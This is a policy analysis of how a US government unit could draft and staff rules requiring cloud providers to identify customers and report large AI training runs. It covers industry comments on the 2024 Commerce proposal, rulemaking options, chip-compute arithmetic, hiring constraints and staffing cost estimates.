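CDT's most serious objection was that a company could not obey the draft rule without breaking the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud company gives them a customer's name, address or payment details. The draft would have made providers send this information to Commerce routinely. CDT also concluded that the general wording of the emergency-powers law could not override such a specific protection. It had no similar legal objection to making providers keep records. The reports on high-risk customers that Egan and Heim propose would raise the same problem, so a new statute for the scheme should include an explicit exception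 to the Act.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, raised a further legal doubt, because the emergency-powers law exempts the flow of information and informational materials across borders. CCIA also considered the proposed exemption too risky to rely on, since Commerce could withdraw it at any time and the draft provided for no notice, appeal or grace period. A provider that lost its exemption would immediately be in breach because it would have no identification programme.

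Many in the industry doubted that checking customers' identities would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and CCIA both cited a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The report found that the checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American cloud services, partly because criminals would buy stolen identities. That argument is strong when the customer is a hacker who needs a cheap server for a week, but much weaker when it is a developer who wants tens of thousands of chips for two months and has to negotiate a contract and pay hundreds of millions of dollars from some account.

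As an alternative, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and the Cyber Threat Alliance had convened companies to design a consortium that would detect abuse jointly. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), IST asked Commerce to make such programmes the normal route and identity checks the fallback. It also asked Commerce to state the minimum that a programme must contain, and to pause the one-year compliance period while companies set one up in good faith.

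Several groups raised privacy and free-speech concerns about the rule. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called it a threat to online speech. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) expressed concern about making providers collect and disclose information on their users.

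In its comment on the draft, the software association BSA suggested a reporting threshold for AI, such as 10²⁶ operations. A joint letter from several trade associations, summarised by SIIA (2024), asked Commerce to handle the AI part in a separate rule. Feldgoise and Dohmen, two Georgetown researchers, also wanted to treat AI reporting separately. They supported customer identification as a first step, but wanted AI reporting to wait until allies adopted matching rules, since foreign developers could otherwise move to foreign providers. They noted that Commerce had never explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had trained and released for anyone to download.

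Even companies that supported know-your-customer rules objected to the draft. Microsoft had publicly proposed such rules for powerful AI in 2023. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the company's April 2024 filing, which opposed "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The two positions are compatible because the 2023 proposal concerned powerful models, while the draft covered nearly everyone who rented a server.

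#### What earlier talks could have changed

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the AI reports lost their legal basis. The customer-identification half of the proposed rule could still go ahead, because a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended the underlying emergency for another year.

Commerce would probably have caught the drafting faults if it had held talks earlier. A meeting with a few resellers would have shown that they hold the customer data. Talks with the Justice Department, which works with the Stored Communications Act all the time, could have revealed the conflict with that Act. Two former government lawyers described the conflict in the online journal Lawfare six days before the deadline. Commerce could also have published its technical conditions for AI models with the draft, so that people could comment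 on a specific number.

Even after talks, hosting companies would have objected to paying for checks, and civil-liberties groups would have objected to storing personal data. But Commerce would have known in 2022 or 2023 which objections it could resolve and which it had to overrule. Instead, it had less than nine months to deal with all of them before the administration changed.

The format made this harder because the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA, CDT, Microsoft, the Institute for Security and Technology and the Georgetown researchers all filed on the last day and could not respond to each other. For example, nobody had to reconcile the coalition's claim that providers cannot see AI training with what operators of large clusters told Heim and colleagues.

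### Committees and negotiated rules

An advisory committee lets officials put questions to industry before they draft any rules. BIS has long used technical advisory committees, including one on information systems that covers computers and chips. Members come from industry and government and typically meet quarterly, partly in closed session so that they can discuss company secrets. Industry members may serve no more than four years in a row. An existing committee can take up a question at its next meeting, while a new one needs a charter and appointments, which can take many months.

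BIS's committees are well suited to advise on which chips to count and how to measure them. They are less suited to questions about customer checks, because their members tend to come from the companies that make and export the technology. Seats also tend to go to firms that can spare an expert for unpaid government work. Egan and Heim suggest a working group on compute under the National AI Advisory Committee, with members from companies, government and universities. That would bring in more people from outside those firms, but the parent committee also deals with jobs, ethics and American leadership in AI, so compute could easily get little attention.

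FinCEN's Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group is a different model. Congress created it in 1992 to bring together banks, their regulators and law enforcement. It usually meets twice a year, and the law exempts it from the usual requirement to hold advisory meetings in public. Investigators can therefore tell banks, without alerting money launderers, which suspicious activity reports led to a case and which were useless. A compute scheme will need similar private discussions once reports start arriving. But a closed group is a poor forum for writing the original rules, because outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped a duty for being useless or for being expensive.

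Negotiated rulemaking gives the participants more power. Under a 1990 law, the agency identifies the groups a rule would affect and invites them onto a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, with a neutral facilitator. The committee tries to agree on a text unanimously, unless its members choose another standard. The agency then usually publishes the text as its proposal, and ordinary notice and comment follows. Supporters hoped that people who had helped write a rule would not sue over it.

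Cary Coglianese tested that hope in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Federal agencies had finished only 35 rules this way by the end of 1996. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for ordinary ones. Opponents challenged six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court (50%), compared with 26% of its rules more generally, by his estimate. Negotiation also created new disputes, such as who got a seat on the committee and what the committee had agreed.

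Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, disputed both comparisons in 2000. Twelve rules are too few to prove that negotiation causes lawsuits, and agencies may have chosen it for the most contentious subjects. But the figures give no reason to expect negotiation to be much faster, and speed is what a compute regulator would need most. A threshold that took 2.8 years to negotiate would be out of date by the time it was issued. Requiring unanimity would also let any large provider veto it.

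### The EU's code of practice

The European Union tried a faster approach in 2024 and 2025. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but describes those duties only in broad terms. The Act called for a code of practice to fill in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

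The European Commission's AI Office ran the process but gave the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, then split into four working groups. The chairs published a first draft in November, a second in December and a third in March 2025, and took written comments on each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the first meeting and ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

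Disputes continued throughout. Authors' and publishers' groups complained that the copyright chapter was too weak, and civil-society groups objected when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most participants did not. No further public draft appeared between March and July, so outsiders could not follow the last changes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

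The independent drafter is the idea most worth borrowing for a compute scheme. Companies had to persuade a professor who had no product to sell, and everyone could compare each public draft with the last. Three drafts were also published in under six months, which is quick by the standards of US rulemaking. But a thousand participants would be far too many for rules that directly affect perhaps a few dozen providers, and a voluntary code would let the provider that most needs checking decline to join. A US agency could let independent experts prepare a discussion draft, but it would still have to put a binding rule through the normal rulemaking procedure.

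### A pilot with a few providers

Some questions are easier to answer by trying the rules out. In a pilot, the unit would ask several providers to apply a draft to real customers for three or four months. A sensible group would include one of the largest cloud companies, a smaller firm that specialises in AI chips and at least one reseller. The providers could measure how long a check takes, how often they fail to identify an owner, and how many customers would cross each proposed threshold. If the unit questions fewer than ten companies, it can avoid the White House approval that a federal agency normally needs before it surveys the public.

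The Stored Communications Act would limit what the volunteers could pass on, at least until Congress makes an exception. They could send totals without names to the unit, and full case files only for customers who consent. That is enough to test a form, but it will not show how someone trying to deceive the provider behaves. The unit should therefore also send in a few fictitious customers with false papers. The provider's management should know about them, but the staff who do the checks should not.

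Companies that volunteer are likely to have compliance departments already, so a check that is cheap for them may be expensive for a smaller competitor. The unit could partly correct for this bias by paying a small provider to take part.

A pilot combined with public drafts and an ordinary comment period looks better than any of these methods alone. The pilot lets the government test claims that comments only assert, and the comment period lets everyone outside the pilot be heard. Negotiated rulemaking would add little beyond giving participants a veto. The government can wait until the scheme is running to set up a closed group like FinCEN's.

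### When the largest providers like the rules

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because officials who know little about data centres will rely on whoever explains them well, and the largest providers have the most people to do so. Those companies may want weak rules, but they may also accept demanding ones, because the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden on smaller competitors. If a scheme requires a compliance team costing $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a cloud business with $20 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $40 million. When the smaller business raises its prices to cover the cost, some of its customers will move to the larger one.

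Egan and Heim expect little trouble of this kind, because their threshold would affect few customers and the providers able to serve them tend to be rich. That seems right when the scheme starts, but less certain as smaller specialist companies buy more chips, or if a provider has to maintain a full programme because a customer might one day cross the threshold. A simple remedy is to let a provider with no customer near the threshold file a short annual statement instead.

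Small providers lobby too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to wait until industry had developed and vetted its own best practices, and to consider binding rules only if evidence still showed a need. Some of that work would be useful, but industry would control the timetable if officials could not regulate until it had finished writing its own standards.

One way to test an industry argument is to see who else makes it. Hosting companies complained that the definition of a large AI model was far too vague, and so did CDT and the Georgetown researchers, who had no cloud business to protect. Officials could largely accept that complaint. The claims about cost came mainly from the companies that would pay, so they needed checking, ideally in a pilot.

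Publishing records is the easiest safeguard. The unit should list every meeting with a company, what the company asked for and whether the draft changed afterwards. Providers will object, sometimes correctly, that these records reveal business secrets. The 2024 proposal handled this problem reasonably by requiring anyone who submitted confidential information to supply a public summary as well. The same approach would work for minutes.

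Reserving seats for small providers and customers helps only if they can attend. A start-up with 30 employees will not send someone to Washington every month, so the unit should offer remote meetings and pay expenses. Customers matter because they face burdens that providers may not mention, such as having to give their directors' home addresses to a cloud company that also competes with them.

Egan and Heim want the outside experts to include AI researchers and people from places with experience of AI regulation, such as the EU. Many researchers receive money or computing credits from the same companies, so they are not automatically independent. Advisers should declare such support, and the unit should have at least one technical adviser who receives none. NIST could supply that person.

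Limits on moving between the unit and industry are harder to get right. US law already bars former officials from representing a company in a specific case that they handled, and makes senior ones wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. But a general regulation usually does not count as a specific case, so an official could write the rules on customer checks and join a provider months later to advise on them. A one-year ban on working for a regulated provider would close that gap for the few people who decide thresholds and penalties. Applying the ban to every engineer in the unit would drive away people whom the government already struggles to hire. It would be better to require most staff to disclose job talks and withdraw from matters that affect the prospective employer.

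### From workshop to final rule in 12 months

The calendar below is an illustration and does not come from any agency or published proposal. It assumes that Congress has already given the unit its powers, including an exception to the Stored Communications Act, and that the unit has enough staff to begin.

| Month | Step | Product | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public workshop with providers, resellers, customers, researchers and civil-liberties groups | Published statement of the risks the rule addresses, and a list of open questions | Unit's director |
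| 2 | Request for data from fewer than ten providers | Number of customers above each possible threshold; account of who holds resellers' customer data | Unit's technical lead, with advice from NIST |
| 3 | Independent experts prepare a first text | Public discussion draft, without penalties or the high-risk profile | Experts draft; the director approves publication |
| 3–5 | Pilot with volunteers | Published figures on time, cost and failed checks | Unit's director |
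| 5 | Closed meetings with State, Defense, Justice and the intelligence agencies | High-risk profile, penalties and proposed threshold | Commerce Secretary |
| 6 | White House review of the proposal | Cleared text and cost estimate | White House budget office |
| 7–8 | Notice and comment for 60 days, with a public hearing halfway through | Complete proposed rule, including the threshold; public file of comments | Commerce Secretary signs the proposal |
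| 9–10 | Analysis of comments and second meeting with pilot providers | Revised text, with a list of changes and who asked for them | Unit's director; disputes go to the Secretary |
| 11 | White House review of the final text | Cleared final rule | White House budget office |
| 12 | Publication | Final rule, plain-language guide and date of the first threshold review | Commerce Secretary |

The hearing in the middle of the comment period lets groups answer one another while they still have a month to write. The unit would publish the general criteria for high-risk customers for comment in month 7, but could withhold details that would help someone evade them. A separate team can build the website where providers will file during the drafting, as Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended in 2024 for customer identification.

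White House review is the most likely cause of delay. The calendar allows one month for each of the two reviews, but the budget office may take 90 days for each, which would stretch the 12 months to 16. The director should therefore show the office early drafts from month 3. If time still runs short, the unit could leave the rules for resellers to a second regulation, since most of the largest customers deal with a provider directly. It should not cut the pilot, because it would then have to set the threshold without knowing how many customers the threshold would cover.

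## The skills the unit needs and how to recruit them

The 12-month calendar depends on a technical lead who can tell whether a provider's customer numbers are right. Most people with that skill work for the providers or for AI developers. The unit has to know which skills it needs before it competes to hire these people, and the easiest way to work that out is to follow a single case.

### One order, eight kinds of expertise

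Suppose a cloud company in Virginia reports that a customer registered in Singapore has ordered 20,000 H100s for 90 days and fits the government's high-risk profile. The unit has a few days to decide whether to allow the order, pause it or ask for more information.

A chip engineer can estimate how large a training run the order allows. At top speed, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above a threshold of 10²⁶. But chips in a large cluster are idle part of the time while data arrives from other chips. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of top speed when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40%, the chips in the Singapore order would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The customer would need about 65% to reach the threshold, and the engineer has to judge whether that is realistic. A colleague who knows data centres can check the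 provider's figures, for example by comparing the number of chips declared with the building's electricity use. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

Analysts can easily get the number of chips wrong. Providers often rent H100s in machines of eight and bill by the machine-hour, so an analyst who reads 2,500 machines on an invoice as 2,500 chips will count only an eighth of the real number. Customers also pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not, so a bill can overstate use. Someone who has worked with cloud billing data will ask about both and know how to look for other accounts that belong to the same customer.

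The unit needs a machine-learning researcher who can judge whether a customer's stated purpose fits the amount of compute it is buying. For example, if a customer said it needed thousands of chips to train a weather model, the researcher would doubt that, because Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast weather model on 32 chips in about four weeks. The same researcher would advise on where to set the reporting threshold and when to move it.

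An ownership analyst works out who controls the customer. If a Chinese investor owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer, the investor's indirect stake is 24%, just below FinCEN's 25% threshold. But the investor controls the holding company and so the whole 40% stake, which may amount to substantial control if the other shareholders' stakes are small. For difficult cases, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

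These checks would not catch a second order the customer has placed with another provider. Data engineers have to build a system that puts both providers' reports into the same format and flags companies that have different names but share a director or bank account. Investigators then interview the people involved and preserve evidence in a form a court will accept. A lawyer decides what the investigators may demand from the provider and judges whether an order to pause access would survive a legal challenge.

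Some staff need security clearances, because an intelligence agency may know something about an investor that no company registry shows. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and normally only US citizens can get one, which excludes many good machine-learning researchers. The research group MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at US institutions, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. Some of them will have become citizens, but the unit should still not require a clearance for work that doesn't need one, such as calculating how a new chip affects the threshold.

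### What a provider can see of a customer's work

The Virginia company could not normally check the claim about a weather model on its own, because a provider can estimate how much computing a customer does, and often what kind, but not what the model is for. Heim and colleagues divide a provider's data into five layers. Providers already have the first three, which are the customer's details, the billing record and measurements of the whole cluster, such as its power use and the traffic between machines. Some also record what happens inside each machine, including how busy the chips and their memory are. Providers do not normally inspect the fifth layer, which contains the customer's code, data and training settings.

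The size of a cluster is the simplest clue to its purpose. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips on one fast network probably intends to train a large model. A company that only runs a finished model can usually split the same number of chips into small groups, each with its own copy of the model, and put the groups in different cities.

Network traffic gives a better idea of how the customer uses the cluster. During training, traffic surges at regular intervals for weeks, because each group of chips processes its own batch of examples and all the groups have to combine their results before the next step. An inference workload rises and falls with users' daily activity, while a training run keeps the chips about equally busy day and night.

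If a customer's chip-hours are too few for a frontier model, nobody needs to classify the work at all.

Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that combines these clues. The provider lists the hardware it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently, runs known workloads on it and records the patterns they produce. The provider then asks each large customer to declare what they are doing, compares the declaration with the patterns and follows up if they don't match. The unit's staff need to know enough to judge whether a provider has done this competently.

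They also need to understand the software's errors. The 95% accuracy that researchers achieved on data from an MIT computing cluster was for recognising ten designs of AI model, not for separating training from inference. Even if software were equally accurate at separating the two, most of its alarms could be false because frontier training is so rare. Suppose a provider has 200 large workloads, four of which are frontier training runs, and its software makes errors 5% of the time in each direction. It would probably flag all four, along with about ten harmless ones. Accuracy in practice might well be lower, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

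A customer could also try to disguise a training run. Heim and colleagues expect this would probably slow the work down. If it made a $350 million run take 20% longer, it would cost about $70 million. That might deter a company, but a government-backed customer could still pay.

The traffic clue has become less reliable because training methods have changed since Heim and colleagues wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. The 2024 paper treated this kind of refinement as a smaller stage after the main training, but in July 2025 the developer xAI said that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. The chips spend much of that time generating answers, so activity inside the cluster looks partly like inference.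 But the answers stay in the data centre instead of going out to users, so outside traffic is still a useful clue.

Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that their DiLoCo method matched ordinary training in a small test while sending 500 times less data. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters (the values a model learns) on up to 112 H100s spread across three continents. That took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way. But a provider that looks only for large, tightly connected clusters could start to miss training runs. The unit needs someone who follows this research and can test providers' software against new methods.

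Customers may eventually be able to prove things about their computing work that providers can't observe. Some chips can run code in a sealed area and issue a signed record of what ran there, so a customer could show that it had trained a weather model without revealing how. Heim and colleagues think this technique needs further development. If the unit begins to accept such proofs, it will also need a security engineer who can tell whether they are reliable.

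### Installed capacity and accumulated use

The unit's staff have to convert between the November 2026 rule's limit on installed capacity, measured in TPP, and Egan and Heim's threshold for accumulated use, measured in operations.

An H100's more exact speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 15,824 TPP, so about 758 chips reach the rule's licensing trigger of 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's data sheet also advertises twice that speed, which applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation. BIS does not count the higher speed, and an official who used it would wrongly conclude that about 379 chips reach the trigger.

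The 758 chips are installed capacity, which is like the width of a water pipe. Accumulated use is like the reading on the meter, and it also depends on time. At 40% of top speed, the chips perform:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. They would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶.

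The same customer can be over one kind of limit and under the other, as the table shows for several orders of H100s running at 40% of top speed. For simplicity, the table applies the TPP limit to each customer separately, although BIS counts all the restricted companies at a data centre together.

| Order | Installed capacity (TPP) | Accumulated operations | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 10²⁴ operations? | Over 10²⁶ operations? |
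|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 7 days | 15.8 million | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| 300 chips for 100 days | 4.7 million | 1.03 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | No |
| 760 chips for 90 days | 12.03 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50,000 chips for 60 days | 791 million | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A customer with 1,000 chips might be testing a product for a week, while one with 300 might be a university group that trains more slowly but ends up with the larger model. A capacity limit applies before the customer has trained anything, which suits a licence. A threshold on accumulated use is a better guide to what the customer has built, but the provider may not learn that someone has crossed it until near the end of the run. The unit could use capacity to decide which customers a provider checks in advance, and accumulated use to decide which cases need a closer look.

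Either number goes out of date as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued for three years, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴. The 758 chips could then do the training in under six months instead of ten and a half years. Even if compute needs halved only every 14 months, the chips would need less than two years.

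A threshold can also stop working as intended when developers change the arithmetic they use. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Its TPP is the same for both, because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length. But a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024, can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. The unit has to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation and tell every provider to count the same way.

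### What government can pay

People who follow chips and training methods this closely are expensive to hire. The maximum salary on the main US civil-service pay scale was about $197,000 a year in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000, excluding any shares. The pay gap is smaller for the unit's other staff. The government already employs many lawyers, investigators and ownership analysts, and a cloud billing specialist from a medium-sized company will usually cost much less than a frontier researcher.

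Hiring is also slow, taking around 100 days on average across the federal government. Direct-hire authority shortens this by letting an agency appoint a qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants first. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, allowed agencies to use this authority for several kinds of AI job, but it does not let them offer higher salaries.

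The same office announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The unit could use such people to build its reporting system, but it would be unwise to rely on them to contradict a cloud company's chief engineer.

### The BIS STRENGTH Act

A bill in Congress would give BIS more freedom over hiring and pay. *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jefferson Shreve, says BIS has persistent trouble recruiting and retaining specialists. The U.S. Senate and House versions of the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (both 2026) would let the head of BIS appoint up to 25 outside specialists at a time without the usual competition. Each could serve for up to five years, and the House version allows one more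 year if national security or foreign policy requires it.

BIS could pay these specialists up to the top rate for the government's senior technical posts, a little under $230,000 in 2026, possibly with a supplement in expensive areas. Total pay, including bonuses and other extras, could not exceed the vice president's, which is about $290,000. That would still be less than many AI companies offer, but it might persuade someone who already wants to do the work.

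Twenty-five is few for an agency whose controls range from chipmaking machines to biotechnology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), asked Congress for 38 engineers and technical experts to support enforcement alone.

Three limits would also make the bill less useful to a reporting scheme. It covers only positions inside BIS, so a separate Commerce unit like the one Egan and Heim propose could not use it. It covers only people from outside the civil service, so BIS could not use it to hire a federal researcher from NIST. The hiring power would also expire five years after the bill became law. Someone appointed in the fourth year could stay until the ninth, but BIS could not use the power to replace anyone who left after the fifth. If Congress wants the scheme to last, it should write a permanent version of this power into the scheme's own statute and make it available to whichever office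 runs the scheme.

The bill has support in both parties but little time left. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 2 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in August in a package of four bills, The Siasat Daily reported. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026), lists no Senate action after the introduction on 7 August.

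In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The BIS STRENGTH Act is not one of them, and it faces the same deadline as the Remote Access Security Act, 3 January 2027.

### Secondments, contractors and conflicts of interest

The unit can bring in staff before the bill passes. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations, but not from cloud companies. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for another two. The home institution can keep paying the person's salary and have the agency reimburse it, which avoids the limits of the civil-service pay scale.

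The Energy Department's national laboratories may be the best place to look for engineers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs Frontier, a supercomputer with more than 37,000 processors of the type used for AI. The laboratory's staff already monitor workloads, networks and power use on that scale, and they don't work for a cloud company. They will have less experience with customers who lie about their identity, because the laboratory selects its users.

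Contractors can build software and train staff, but federal rules require government employees to make certain decisions, such as what a regulation means or whether to impose a penalty. But if a contractor writes the software that looks for structuring, and nobody else understands how it works, the contractor effectively decides which customers the unit examines. The contract should therefore give the unit the code, and at least one of the unit's own engineers should work on the software from the start. The unit also has to check who else pays the contractor, since many software and consulting firms depend on business from the large cloud companies.

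Recruits from industry often own shares in their former employer. US criminal law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. Holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies involved in a specific case are exempt, but an engineer with several years at Microsoft or Amazon may own many times that. The engineer can sell the shares, and the government can let officials who must sell postpone the capital gains tax. Shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over are a bigger problem, because the engineer usually loses them by leaving.

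Ethics rules also generally keep new officials away from cases that involve their former employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission. This could cause staffing problems because the market has so few large providers. If the unit hired all its billing specialists from Amazon, none of them could normally work on a case about Amazon in their first year. The unit should recruit from several companies and include at least one person who has worked only for the providers' customers.

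The U.S. Senate version of the BIS STRENGTH Act states that federal ethics and conflict-of-interest rules still apply to the specialists. The U.S. House of Representatives version does not mention these rules, but they would probably apply anyway because it sets aside only hiring and pay rules. The Senate wording is better because it prevents disputes over whether the ethics rules apply.

### How Britain and the EU hired technical staff

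Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, shows how quickly a government can recruit if it pays more than a normal civil-service salary. When Ian Hogarth became chair of its predecessor, a government taskforce, in 2023, the department responsible had one frontier AI researcher. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of a normal civil-service salary and an allowance for technical skills.

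The institute also recruited well-known people early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which probably made it more attractive to other researchers. Its staff can test models before their release and publish what they find. A compute regulator can offer less of this because much of its work will resemble auditing and most of its findings will be secret, so the same salaries might attract fewer applicants.

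The EU AI Office's work is more like the unit's, because it supervises companies under a binding law. It recruits under the European Commission's ordinary staff rules. In early 2024 the Commission advertised for technology specialists on temporary contracts, which normally cannot exceed six years. Pay in that category started at about €4,000 a month before allowances. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it is not comparable with the British count of technical staff.

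The Commission took much longer to fill its most senior technical post. In late 2024 it advertised for a lead scientific adviser at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, and it had not appointed one by mid-2025. It has also looked elsewhere for expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, and the AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent scientists who can alert the office to dangerous models.

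A panel like this could help a compute regulator review its threshold once or twice a year. It would help less with the Singapore order, which needs an answer within days from someone allowed to see the customer's confidential file. The British pay allowance is a better model for that work because it raises pay for scarce skills without creating a separate pay scale for the whole office.

### What to borrow and what to keep

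The unit can borrow people from other agencies for occasional work that those agencies also do. Tracing a shell company, for example, is much the same job at the Treasury as at a compute regulator. But no other agency will know that one provider's reports leave out reserved capacity, or that another changed its definition of a chip-hour last spring. People learn such things by working with the reports, and the unit loses that knowledge when they leave.

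| Skill | Who could lend it | What the unit should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Energy Department laboratories; BIS | An engineer responsible for the conversion rules |
| Cloud billing and usage data | Agencies that buy cloud services, though they see only the customer's side | Permanent specialists from the start |
| Machine learning | NIST; universities | At least one researcher responsible for revising the threshold |
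| Corporate ownership | FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office | A small team once reports arrive regularly |
| Data engineering | US Tech Force; contractors | The engineers who maintain and change the system |
| Investigation | BIS agents; Justice Department | Staff who manage each case and know the provider |
| Law | Commerce Department lawyers | A lawyer who specialises in the scheme's statute |
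| Classified information | Intelligence agencies | Two cleared officials who can order a pause, in case one is away |

Borrowed staff still answer to their home departments. If a sanctions crisis begins, the Treasury will want its ownership analysts back, probably when the unit needs them too. Each secondment agreement should therefore set a minimum length of stay and require notice before the home department recalls anyone.

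If the unit appoints ten specialists on five-year fixed terms in its first few months, it could lose all ten at the same time. It could instead give some of them two- or three-year terms, and have each successor start a few months before the specialist they are replacing leaves.

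## How many people and how much money

The unit needs all eight kinds of expertise whatever its size. How many people it needs depends on how many providers it supervises, how many reports they send and how many suspected violations it investigates. A simple formula turns those numbers into an estimate:

staff = (providers × supervision hours + reports × review hours + investigations × case hours) ÷ productive hours + fixed core

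Supervision hours are the time staff spend each year checking one provider's procedures, and review hours are the time they spend reading one report and deciding what to do about it. Productive hours are the hours one employee works in a year. The government pays a full-time employee for about 2,080 hours, of which roughly 1,600 remain after holidays, leave, sickness and training. The fixed core is the staff who write the rules, maintain the systems, revise the threshold and manage the office, all of whom the unit would need even if it received no reports.

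### Two illustrative schemes

The table below applies the formula to two imaginary schemes, and every input is an assumption. The narrow scheme resembles Egan and Heim's and covers a few very large customers, so staff look closely at each provider and report. The broad scheme is closer to the 2024 proposed cloud rule and covers most companies that rent out servers. Most of its reports are routine, and staff spend an average of one hour on each.

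| Work | Narrow scheme | Staff | Broad scheme | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising providers | 30 × 200 hours | 3.75 | 1,500 × 40 hours | 37.5 |
| Reviewing reports | 500 × 12 hours | 3.75 | 50,000 × 1 hour | 31.25 |
| Investigations | 40 × 400 hours | 10 | 500 × 400 hours | 125 |
| Fixed core | | 20 | | 60 |
| Total | | about 38 | | about 254 |
| Cost at $250,000 a person | | $9.4 million | | $63.4 million |

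In both schemes, investigations take more staff time than supervision and review combined. They cost $2.5 million in the narrow scheme and about $31 million in the broad one. The narrow scheme's core costs more than its investigations, at $5 million. A core of 20 would allow two people for each of the eight specialisms, plus a director, a deputy and two administrators. With two people per specialism, the unit would still have a chip engineer, for example, when the other was on holiday.

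The least certain input is the 400 hours per investigation, a quarter of one person's working year. That might be enough for a customer who named a false owner and admits it when asked, but it would not be enough for a chain of shell companies in four countries. If the average case took 1,000 hours, the narrow scheme would need about 53 people and the broad one about 441. No other input changes the total as much, so the unit should record the time spent on each case from its first month of operation.

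### Better figures for the inputs

The best official guide to the number of providers is Commerce's estimate that its 2024 proposed cloud rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. Both schemes fall within that range. Raising the number of companies in the broad scheme from 1,500 to 1,837 would add only about eight people. But if the Internet Infrastructure Coalition was right that the definition could fit more than 17,000 companies, spending 40 hours supervising each one would take 425 people. A loosely written definition could therefore cost the government more than any later decision by the unit's managers.

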